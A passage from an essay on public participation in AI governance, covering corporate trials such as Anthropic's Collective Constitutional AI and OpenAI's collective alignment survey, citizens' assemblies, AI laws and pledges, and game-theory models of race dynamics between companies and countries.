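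Staff also supplied 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them from the Standard constitution. They removed a participant's proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot couldn't do that. AI agents can now send emails, so the question has become practical, and many people would probably like a say in it.

Staff kept the 95 public ideas with the most support because the Standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and matching that number let the training method work without changes. This was a sensible engineering reason, but the cut-off also determined which of the public's ideas counted. Staff included each idea only once, so the public had no way to stress what it cared about most, whereas the Standard constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

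The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The models' scores were close.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
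| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues label this measure "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it isn't clear which model the raters thought was safer. They treat the gap as only just statistically significant.

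The models differed more clearly in a test of social stereotypes, where the Public model showed less bias in all nine areas, including disability. It also answered some questions that the Standard model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model refused questions about political opinions more often, which probably explains why its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less.

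These results show that a company can train a model on rules the public wrote without making it noticeably less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model obeys those rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure obedience. The researchers also compared only one model for each constitution, so another training run might have produced a somewhat different gap in bias.

Participants agreed with one another a good deal. On a scale where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. That would fit a vote of 85% in favour, 10% against and 5% passing. Huang and colleagues hope such agreement means public input could transcend party divisions.

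Much of this agreement may come from the wording, though. Hardly anyone objects to a respectful chatbot, but people can still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses an existing dataset of people's preferences about AI, says the search for a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". People disagreed openly about how human an AI should seem and what limits it should have. The study recommends letting models differ between users and asking people about specific trade-offs.

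In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which its staff wrote in consultation with outside experts. This is a much more conventional way to write company rules. A reasonable argument for it is that a single team can write a document that deals with conflicts between principles, whereas the 2023 trial selected principles one at a time and left the model to resolve the conflicts. But staff could draft the text and still ask a public panel to settle the hardest conflicts, such as when a chatbot should break a user's confidence to protect someone else. Expert consultation can improve the answer to that question, but it does not give Anthropic a mandate to impose it.

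### OpenAI's survey for the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 with its Democratic Inputs programme, which gave grants to ten outside teams to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the company's rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger study that followed in August 2025. Participants judged actual answers rather than general statements about respect or honesty. Each person read five to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

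OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, as seems likely, a model that ranked them at random would agree with people half the time, so the result is well above chance but less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI also concedes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. That training may have led it to agree with the participants even where the Model Spec was vague. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would accept the Model Spec if they read it.

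OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested new wording, and checked whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a million people this closely.

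OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey hadn't covered. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. The company rejected a popular proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

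OpenAI's argument about political targeting is good. A participant who ranks one answer to one request has little reason to think about millions of voters each receiving a message written for them. But OpenAI could have gone back to the participants, explained the risk and asked again. It acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them. When a company finds that people haven't considered an important fact, telling them is usually better than deciding what they would have said.

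OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy, in which its platform rules take priority over users' wishes. Public input therefore had the least influence over the rules that are hardest for users to override. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the public feedback methods it was investing in.

### What 81,000 Claude users were asked

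Anthropic's biggest exercise reached far more people but used much less specific questions. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages. The results appeared in March 2026. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the exercise as plausibly the largest study of its kind.

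The interviewer asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better and more meaningful work, at 19%, and that 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable, at 27%. People could raise more than one worry. Weak governance was mentioned by 15%, malicious use by 13%, and a risk to human existence or control by 7%. About 12% complained that AI was too restricted.

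The participants were Claude users who chose to take part, so even a large number of interviews doesn't make the sample representative. Anthropic acknowledges that these users had already found AI valuable enough to keep using it, and that asking about their hopes before their fears may have made their answers more positive.

Anthropic (2026) reports a separate survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov conducted in November and December 2025 and weighted to match the population. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% of respondents put slowing its development for safety among their top three answers. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were much less likely to favour slowing or stopping AI development. A study of Claude users would therefore tend to understate support for a slower pace, however many users it included.

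The interviews show that a company can hold tens of thousands of conversations in a week, and Landemore would like to use this capacity for a global consultation. The interviews were much better suited to finding out what people care about than to making a decision. For example, someone who says she worries about malicious use hasn't said how much of it she would tolerate in return for better medical research.

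### Which decisions the public touched

Most of the trials were about how a model should behave. Only Anthropic's survey of Americans came close to the other decisions.

| Decision | What the companies asked |
|---|---|
| Research priorities | What people most hope AI will do, but not how a company should divide its budget |
| Pace of development | Whether slowing down should be among the top three measures, but not for how long or at what cost |
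| Capability thresholds | Nothing |
| Release of a model | Nothing |
| Model behaviour | What rules chatbots and agents should follow, and which answers are best |

In that survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. A company could treat this as a reason to spend more on medical research, but it would still have to decide how much more, and what to cut. Anthropic says its proposals for compulsory independent testing and for government power to block or recall dangerous models are relevant to the findings, but it doesn't claim that the survey led to them.

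Companies have innocent reasons to start with chatbot behaviour. People can judge a chatbot's answer without confidential information, and staff can change a rule without delaying a product. But the companies have mostly consulted the public about features that people can avoid by switching products. The public has a stronger claim to a say over risks it can't escape.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It finds the case for sharing power strongest where a decision burdens outsiders who can't reasonably opt out, and where the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Its examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that their method doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions. They worry that it could distract people from work on those decisions,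 or that someone might present it as suitable for making them.

### How much power the participants had

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a measure of how far a company has shared its power. They adapted the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how control passes gradually from a driver to a machine, to describe how it passes from a company or government to a democratic process. The table shows their levels applied to a limit on the risk of attacks on hospitals.

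| Level | What the company does | How it would set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Decides alone | Executives choose it |
| L1 | Asks for advice when it wants some | A public panel recommends a limit, and executives decide what to do with it |
| L2 | Applies the public's decision by default | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
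| L3 | Accepts a binding decision | The panel's rule takes effect without a veto, if it is feasible and within the panel's remit |
| L4 | Commits to start a binding process under set conditions | A new panel meets automatically before each major release |
| L5 | Gives up control of the process itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

The levels measure how much power people have but not how well they use it. An uninformed panel with a binding vote could do more damage than a thoughtful one that only gives advice. So Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to hand over a decision, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. The next table applies some of their questions to the two trials that came closest to changing a model's rules.

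| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Did participants represent the people affected? | Partly: US adults who already knew of generative AI | Partly: people from 19 countries who could read English |
| Were they well informed? | Not very: instructions and answers to common questions, but no examples of model behaviour | Partly: actual answers, but not their wider consequences |
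| Did they deliberate? | No, they wrote statements and voted separately | No, they ranked answers separately |
| Could the company apply the result directly? | Mostly, after staff had merged and reworded it | No, staff and models had to infer proposals |
| Can outsiders check the work? | Largely: the voting data and analysis are public | Partly: the data are public, but the review was internal |
| Did the company commit to the result in advance? | Only to using it to train a chatbot | No |
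| Level | L1, arguably | L1 |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's trial at L1, and note that Anthropic later used a clause from it to help train a model it released. The trial could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. OpenAI's survey also belongs at L1, since the company chose the subject and decided afterwards what to adopt. Meta's forums are at L1 too, although their participants had more chance to deliberate than participants in either trial in the table.

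Meta has gone further in content moderation, where its Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions, at L4, on whether the company was right to remove or keep individual posts. The board wasn't designed to represent the public, and its advice on wider policy isn't binding. Still, it shows that a technology company can give up final authority over some decisions and continue to operate.

### Whether companies use participation to win acceptance

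Critics of these trials say that a company picks a safe subject, keeps the result advisory, and then presents the exercise as evidence that the public had a say. The company spends money on the trial without giving up any authority.

The trials fit the first two parts of this criticism quite well. Meta's topics came from its products, OpenAI chose the requests, and Anthropic wrote the questions for its own users. No company committed to adopting the public's answers. Such consultations can still be useful, but the sponsor can decide which disagreements come up and which matter.

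After the 2023 forum, Meta announced that participants had become more positive about AI and that it planned more such events. Participants may have changed their views because they learned something, not because they were manipulated, but a company that sells AI benefits from such a shift whether or not it acts on anyone's advice.

Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that sharing power over some important decisions would cost much less than reacting to regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. Two of them worked at Meta when they wrote this, and several others belonged to organisations that promote or support public deliberation. Their argument could strengthen the critics' suspicion. It may persuade an executive to hold a citizens' panel, but she may then choose the weakest one that would keep regulators away.

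The companies have also published unflattering findings and limitations, which they probably would have left out if they only wanted good publicity. Anthropic reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution in its survey, while 43% trust independent experts. OpenAI admitted that a largely automated process might not give its rules enough legitimacy, and released its data so that others could examine them. Huang and colleagues said they did not want to claim that their participants spoke for the US public as a whole.

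Defenders also argue that early trials are valuable even when they change little. Ovadya and colleagues think companies need practice before they can handle binding decisions, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would rather compare a company with its own past or its competitors than with a perfect democracy. The trials have taught people something. For example, Huang and colleagues learned from a pilot that participants needed sample statements, and OpenAI learned what an automated reading of people's views can miss.

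If trials set precedents, later ones should give the public more power than earlier ones, but so far there is little sign of this. Meta's forums remained advisory as their topics moved from the metaverse to chatbots and agents. OpenAI made some progress, from paying for experiments in 2023 to changing its own rules in 2025. Anthropic went roughly the other way. In 2023 it trained a model on principles that the public had chosen, but two years later it interviewed 80 times as many people without giving them a vote on any rule. The argument that trials set precedents was persuasive in 2023, when nobody knew whether a model trained on publicly chosen principles would work, but it becomes less persuasive with each new trial that is only advisory.

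A company could reach the next level while keeping its veto. Before its 2025 survey, OpenAI could have published the grounds on which it would reject a proposal, such as a serious risk to people who weren't in the survey, and promised to adopt all other proposals. It could still have refused to allow tailored political messages, but participants could have checked that refusal against the grounds it had published in advance.

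## How public priorities can bind companies and governments

A promise like that would bind OpenAI only until its executives changed their minds, and a government can ignore the public almost as easily between elections. The Trump administration has rejected a slowdown despite the polls, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. For the public's priorities to bind anyone, somebody with power over AI companies must either be required to act on them or face consequences for refusing.

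### Why good advice often changes nothing

EUROPTA, a European research project, compared 16 participatory exercises in technology assessment. Hennen reports which factors determined whether politicians and interest groups took up the results in debate. Many exercises did not achieve this, even though it is less demanding than changing a decision.

An exercise had little chance of success once interest groups had taken firm positions and a political decision was due soon. It did better while people were still defining the problem, as with sustainable development at the end of the 1990s.

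Institutional ties to politicians also mattered. When academics ran an exercise on their own initiative, hardly anyone in politics noticed. The Danish Board of Technology and, to a lesser extent, the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands got more attention, because each had a defined role in advising politicians and worked in a country used to involving the public. Sixteen cases are too few to separate the effects of these two advantages, so a government that copied the Danish board in a country less used to public involvement might not get the same results. Such ties can also be lost. Denmark withdrew the board's public funding around 2012, and the board continued as an independent foundation.

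By these standards, the overall pace of frontier AI was a bad subject for a new citizens' panel by late 2026, because companies, campaigners and governments had all taken positions on it. The weight to give harm to hospitals and the length of a repair period were much better subjects, because few groups had a fixed view on either.

France made its citizens about the strongest commitment a government can make without passing a law. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people, chosen by lottery, how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. They made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a 110 km/h motorway speed limit. A dispute about the other 146 has continued ever since.

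The government said it was acting on more than 100 of the convention's proposals. In spring 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about 10% unchanged, weakened 37% and dropped 53%. Partial adoption explains some of the gap. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, and parliament settled on two and a half. A minister can count that as a proposal carried out even if members of the convention consider it weakened. But even with every weakened proposal included, Reporterre's figures come to only about 70, so the government and Reporterre also disagreed about what counts as action. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

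Macron's promise failed partly because it was too broad. No president can guarantee that parliament will pass 149 measures unchanged, and "without filter" didn't specify what would happen when parliament amended one. A narrower promise would have been easier to enforce. The government could have agreed to say by a fixed date whether it had adopted, changed or rejected each proposal, and to let the members, or someone else independent of ministers, tally the outcomes.

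Ireland had a clearer route because its constitution can change only by referendum. When a citizens' assembly recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion, the government knew that the change would require one. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, which was not binding, and voters then approved the change in a binding referendum in 2018, by about 66% to 34%.

### Laws, contracts and pledges

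AI companies answer to several kinds of outside authority, and each has a different place where the public's priorities could enter.

| Route | Who sets the standard | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| EU law on general-purpose models | Legislators set the duties, a code of practice fills them in, and companies propose how much risk is acceptable | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or losing the EU market for the model |
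| California's frontier AI law | Legislators define a catastrophe, and companies write the framework for preventing one | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Federal purchasing (a proposal) | 100 citizens choose among drafts | Government contracts |
| The White House accord | The companies and the president | Its reputation |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order stronger safeguards, and as a last resort make the company withdraw it. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that explains how to comply, after hearing from about a thousand participants. But a company that signs the code defines its own levels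 of risk and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Although the Commission can dispute the explanation, it still starts from the company's judgment.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Legislators defined a catastrophe as an event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI set its threshold far higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difference is good evidence that OpenAI's choice was never a technical matter. But the legislators didn't specify an acceptable probability for such an event, and they left each company to choose its own thresholds. The laws on independent verifiers that California added in September will help show whether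 a company follows its framework, but verifiers can't make the framework itself stricter.

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A single Californian fine of $1 million is about 13 minutes' revenue.

Either kind of law could give a citizens' assembly real force without letting it legislate. Suppose the law asks an assembly to recommend a limit on the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital, then gives the regulator 90 days to adopt that limit or publish its reasons for choosing another. If the regulator does neither, the assembly's limit takes effect. The regulator could still reject the limit, but a court could check whether it had given reasons, as the American judges did in the airbag case. Elected legislators would have authorised the procedure and could repeal it.

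A government can also bind companies through the contracts it awards. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans who serve for two years. After three months of briefing, they would choose three model constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models behaved under each draft, and could recall the council if new capabilities made a chosen constitution inadequate.

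Frazier's design relies on choosing among finished drafts, which is easier than writing one and avoids the staff editing that weakened Anthropic's 2023 trial. Companies wouldn't be forced to comply, so Congress wouldn't have to regulate the output of private models. Frazier also expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would extend the council's influence. The public has a strong claim to a say in the models government uses, because someone applying for a pension can't choose which model the pension office uses.

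One weakness is that experts from government and industry would write the briefing, so the companies would help teach the people who judge their drafts. Another is that letting companies choose among three constitutions lowers the standard on any particular question. If two constitutions require a model to keep a user's confidences in an emergency and one requires it to call for help, a company can pick whichever suits it, regardless of what most of the council thought.

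Procurement is a poor way to control the pace of development, because companies will comply only if that costs them less than losing the contracts. Suppose federal work earns a company $200 million a year. It will accept a constitution that costs $50 million to adopt. If the council could also demand a two-month delay that cost $500 million in lost sales, the company would give up the contracts. Companies would therefore accept most rules about behaviour to keep their contracts, but not rules about whether to build a model at all.

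Companies give up the least when they make pledges. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its controls, but the accord leaves the signatories to decide whether those controls are strict enough.

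A pledge can still be a useful first step. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) outlines a path from voluntary promises between companies to binding rules and an international enforcement body. A company that has hired an auditor for a year can hardly tell a legislature that auditing is impossible. Hennen makes a similar point about the European Commission, whose critics dismissed its talk of citizen participation as rhetoric. He thinks even a voluntary commitment causes some "democratic friction", because people can compare it with what the Commission does. This effect is modest, but larger than an unwritten understanding would have.

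### Making public support a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give the public something closer to a veto. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as politicians and celebrities with widely differing political views.

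This puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives scientists and the public separate vetoes. The arrangement is attractive in theory, and unlike most of the proposals here, it covers the decision to build rather than the behavior of the finished product.

No one is required to measure either condition. It is unclear whether there is a consensus if 85% of specialists think superintelligence would be safe and 15% expect it to kill everyone. Public buy-in could mean 51% in an American poll, two-thirds in a referendum in every country, or the approval of a global assembly, and these would often give different answers. The conditions also overlap, because scientists can't agree that a system is safe until someone has set the acceptable level of risk. The public would therefore need to decide first how much risk to accept, and later whether to go ahead.

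In July 2026, employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In its central sentence, quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" for safety work. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety among the other signatories.

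People who build frontier models have no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for limits on their own work, so the letter deserves weight as evidence of danger. But it doesn't specify who could use the option or what would trigger it. If only chief executives can use it, the companies already had it in August, when OpenAI paused and restarted as it saw fit. A citizens' assembly could set the trigger in advance. For example, it could decide that a company must stop scaling up a model that has reached Critical until an outside evaluator has confirmed the safeguards.

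### Landemore's global consultation

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants to ask most of the world's people at once what they want from AI. She would prefer to hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one, but she doubts there is time, so her plan has three tiers that run at different speeds.

In the first, companies would use their chatbots to interview hundreds of millions of people about what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, more people than any government or broadcaster has ever been able to hold a conversation with. Several companies' models would then combine the answers into a draft constitution within months, with separate results by region to keep disagreements visible. Landemore expects, for example, that people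 in the West would be more concerned with individual privacy, and people in Africa and India with development and control over data.

In the second tier, people discuss the draft online with the help of AI facilitators and can correct or replace what the models wrote. In the third, countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly then uses the results to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore sees the United Nations as the natural convener.

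She acknowledges that chatbot users aren't a fair sample of humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. A summary by such models could leave out the views that a global consultation is meant to find. Using several models would leave a record of where they disagreed, but a few companies would still control all of them.

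Landemore answers that early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected them without throwing them away. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since the correction often took more than a century and the excluded had to fight for it. It also fits poorly with her own reason for hurrying. If time is short, the first tier may be the only one that ever happens, so the least representative text would be in force when the most important decisions were made. It would help if the interim draft lapsed after, say, 18 months unless an assembly of actual people had confirmed it.

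Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, raises a related objection to all deliberation that relies on AI, which is that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it to serve democratic ends. A government that can't check how OpenAI's model summarised 10 million interviews would have to take the company's word for what the public wants. OpenAI would need to give the raw answers, with names removed, to an independent body that could run its own analysis.

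To explain why anyone would obey a constitution that companies assembled from chatbot interviews, Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. The comparison with the declaration leaves out that governments negotiated it and that the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 with no votes against. States had promised to uphold it, even if many kept that promise badly. The AI constitution would have no such promise behind it until governments adopted it.

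### Would rivals wait for each other?

Even a government that wanted to follow the public's wishes might fear falling behind. Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules, so the race with China protects the race among companies from such rules.

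They compare both races to the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their places, but if one leaves to catch a hare alone, the stag escapes. The stag would feed everyone for days and the hare is a small meal, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

Suppose two rivals each choose to pace development or to race, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both pace, each gets 4. A rival that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that paces alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other paces, pacing yields 4p on average, so a rival does better by pacing only if it can trust the other to pace with a probability above 75%.

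If racing against a rival who paces instead yields 5, because the racer gains a decisive lead, then with the other numbers unchanged, racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p. That is more than 4p for every possible p.

| Chance that the rival paces | Value of pacing | Value of racing, if a lead is worth 3 | Value of racing, if a lead is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
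| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The last column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing even when it is certain the other will pace, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 4. Reassurance makes things worse in this case, because a side that races does best when its rival is sure to pace.

Landemore and Tang think the real races are stag hunts, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Hendrix quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins," which fits a prisoner's dilemma much better. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous a race is. Suppose pacing together is worth 4, and a lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if the race ends in disaster. A lead is then worth 5 on average if the chance of disaster is one in six, and 3 if it is one in two. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag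 hunt at one in three, where a lead is also worth 4. This example is simplified by keeping the value of a race between both sides fixed at 3. If one government believes it is in a stag hunt and the other believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, pacing fails.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him within hours. These public statements are weaker evidence of the companies' intentions than they look. In the stag hunt above, a company that meant to race would gain nothing by persuading others to pace, so such statements would be believable. In the prisoner's dilemma, persuading others would raise its payoff by 2, so it would make the same statements whether or not it meant them. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) notes that Altman later stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

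According to the same article, Amodei limited his proposed slowdown among democratic countries' companies to what America's lead over China allows, because anything more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In the stag hunt model, a lead makes pacing alone less risky. If the payoff for pacing alone rises from 0 to 2, the trust needed falls from 75% to 50%. But the country behind lacks this protection and may suspect that a pause is meant to preserve its rival's advantage. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition", which doesn't suggest that it was reassured.

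I suspect that whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on the kind of AI. They probably are when the AI is an ordinary improvement to a coding assistant, because a lead is worth money and the chance of disaster is small. For AI that designs its own successors without supervision, a lead may be worth very little to anyone who can't control the result. Tang's view allows for this difference. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records that Tang, speaking to a Japanese news programme two days before the essay appeared, compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation, which is known to be safe, should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for unknown territory should go to safer uses. Each side would give up much less under a global agreement limited to that riskier work than under one covering all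 AI.

### What an assembly adds to verification

Embedded evaluators could verify that a company is pacing its AI development. Landemore and Tang want their global assembly, which would be independent of AI companies and national governments, to be the observer that all sides trust.

An evaluator's report is more useful the less often the evaluator would be fooled. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that an American company is really pacing, and an evaluator reports that it is. If the evaluator would always confirm true pacing, but would also be fooled by half of the companies that were secretly racing, Beijing's confidence should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%. That is just enough to make pacing as good as racing. If only a fifth of the companies secretly racing could fool the evaluator, Beijing's confidence should rise to about 88%.

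An assembly of lay people would not directly lower that error. Its members can't find a hidden training run, and more inspectors with better access would help far more. But an assembly might make the report harder for Beijing to dismiss. It could choose evaluators from several countries, question them in public and state whether they had answered. This would be useful only if the evaluators gave the assembly enough information to judge, and it still would not see the most sensitive evidence.

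The stronger case for an assembly is that somebody has to define pacing. One company may count a two-week pause in training as pacing, while its rival keeps training and delays a release. Inspectors can't report a breach until they know the rule. According to The Korea Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. If either government or one of the companies wrote the definition, the other side would see it as an attempt to win. An assembly with members from around the world might avoid that suspicion.

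An assembly could also make cheating politically riskier. A president who breaks a secret understanding with a rival loses little at home, but one who openly defies a limit proposed by a respected assembly and supported by his own voters may lose votes. In the earlier case, a lead is worth 5. If a government caught racing against a rival who paces would lose 2, and the chance of being caught is 80%, the average value of that lead falls to 3.4. The game is a stag hunt again, and each side needs to be about 83% sure that the other will pace. If the chance of being caught is below 50%, the lead is still worth more than 4 and both sides race. Verification and penalties only work together, and an assembly's disapproval is a much lighter penalty in a country where voters can't remove the government.

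### Speed, mandate and enforcement

Critics can reasonably object that AI develops faster than any assembly can act. Setting limits in advance, as *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* also recommends, is a good answer for the kinds of emergency that somebody expected. International bodies can also form quickly when governments want them. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But those governments were worried about a common supplier, whereas an AI rule needs the cooperation of the countries with the most to lose from it.

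A global assembly's mandate is harder to establish. If its 100 members were matched to the world's population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. The other 79 would come from countries that together have roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, if The Korea Times' estimates of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are right. Landemore and Tang find this composition attractive because those 79 would speak for most of the people at risk. An American senator would object that four Americans could be outvoted on an American industry, and that nobody elected even those four. That is a reasonable objection to giving the assembly authority to command. The assembly would still have a good claim to be heard, and legislatures could give its proposals legal force in their own countries through a procedure like the 90-day rule.

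Some of the institutions already exist. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, though these countries don't train frontier models. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by research and civil society groups, wants to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue. EUROPTA's findings suggest that the Dialogue is a sensible place to seek influence, since it is new and has a formal link to governments.

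Enforcement therefore depends on what those other countries can withhold. Finland, Norway and more than 20 others have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. IPS Journal says the UN Security Council should have considered the plan when it met in September to discuss AI. The same article warns that governments agreed on a 15% minimum corporate tax in 2021, but the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States in 2025. Landemore's threat to exclude defectors from computing power has a similar weakness, because a coalition without the United States can't restrict access to chips and data centres that are mostly American.

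Such a coalition does control access to its customers. If the EU and 20 other countries refused to admit any model trained in breach of an agreed limit, a company would have to weigh a faster release at home against the loss of those markets. If they provided 30% of its $40 billion in annual revenue, losing them for a year would cost $12 billion, ten times the maximum European fine. The company might still race if it expected the next model to be worth more than that, and the US government might retaliate with tariffs. The threat also wouldn't prevent a company from training a model and using it only internally, which is where the most dangerous work on self-improving AI would probably happen. Only the government with jurisdiction over the facility can stop that.
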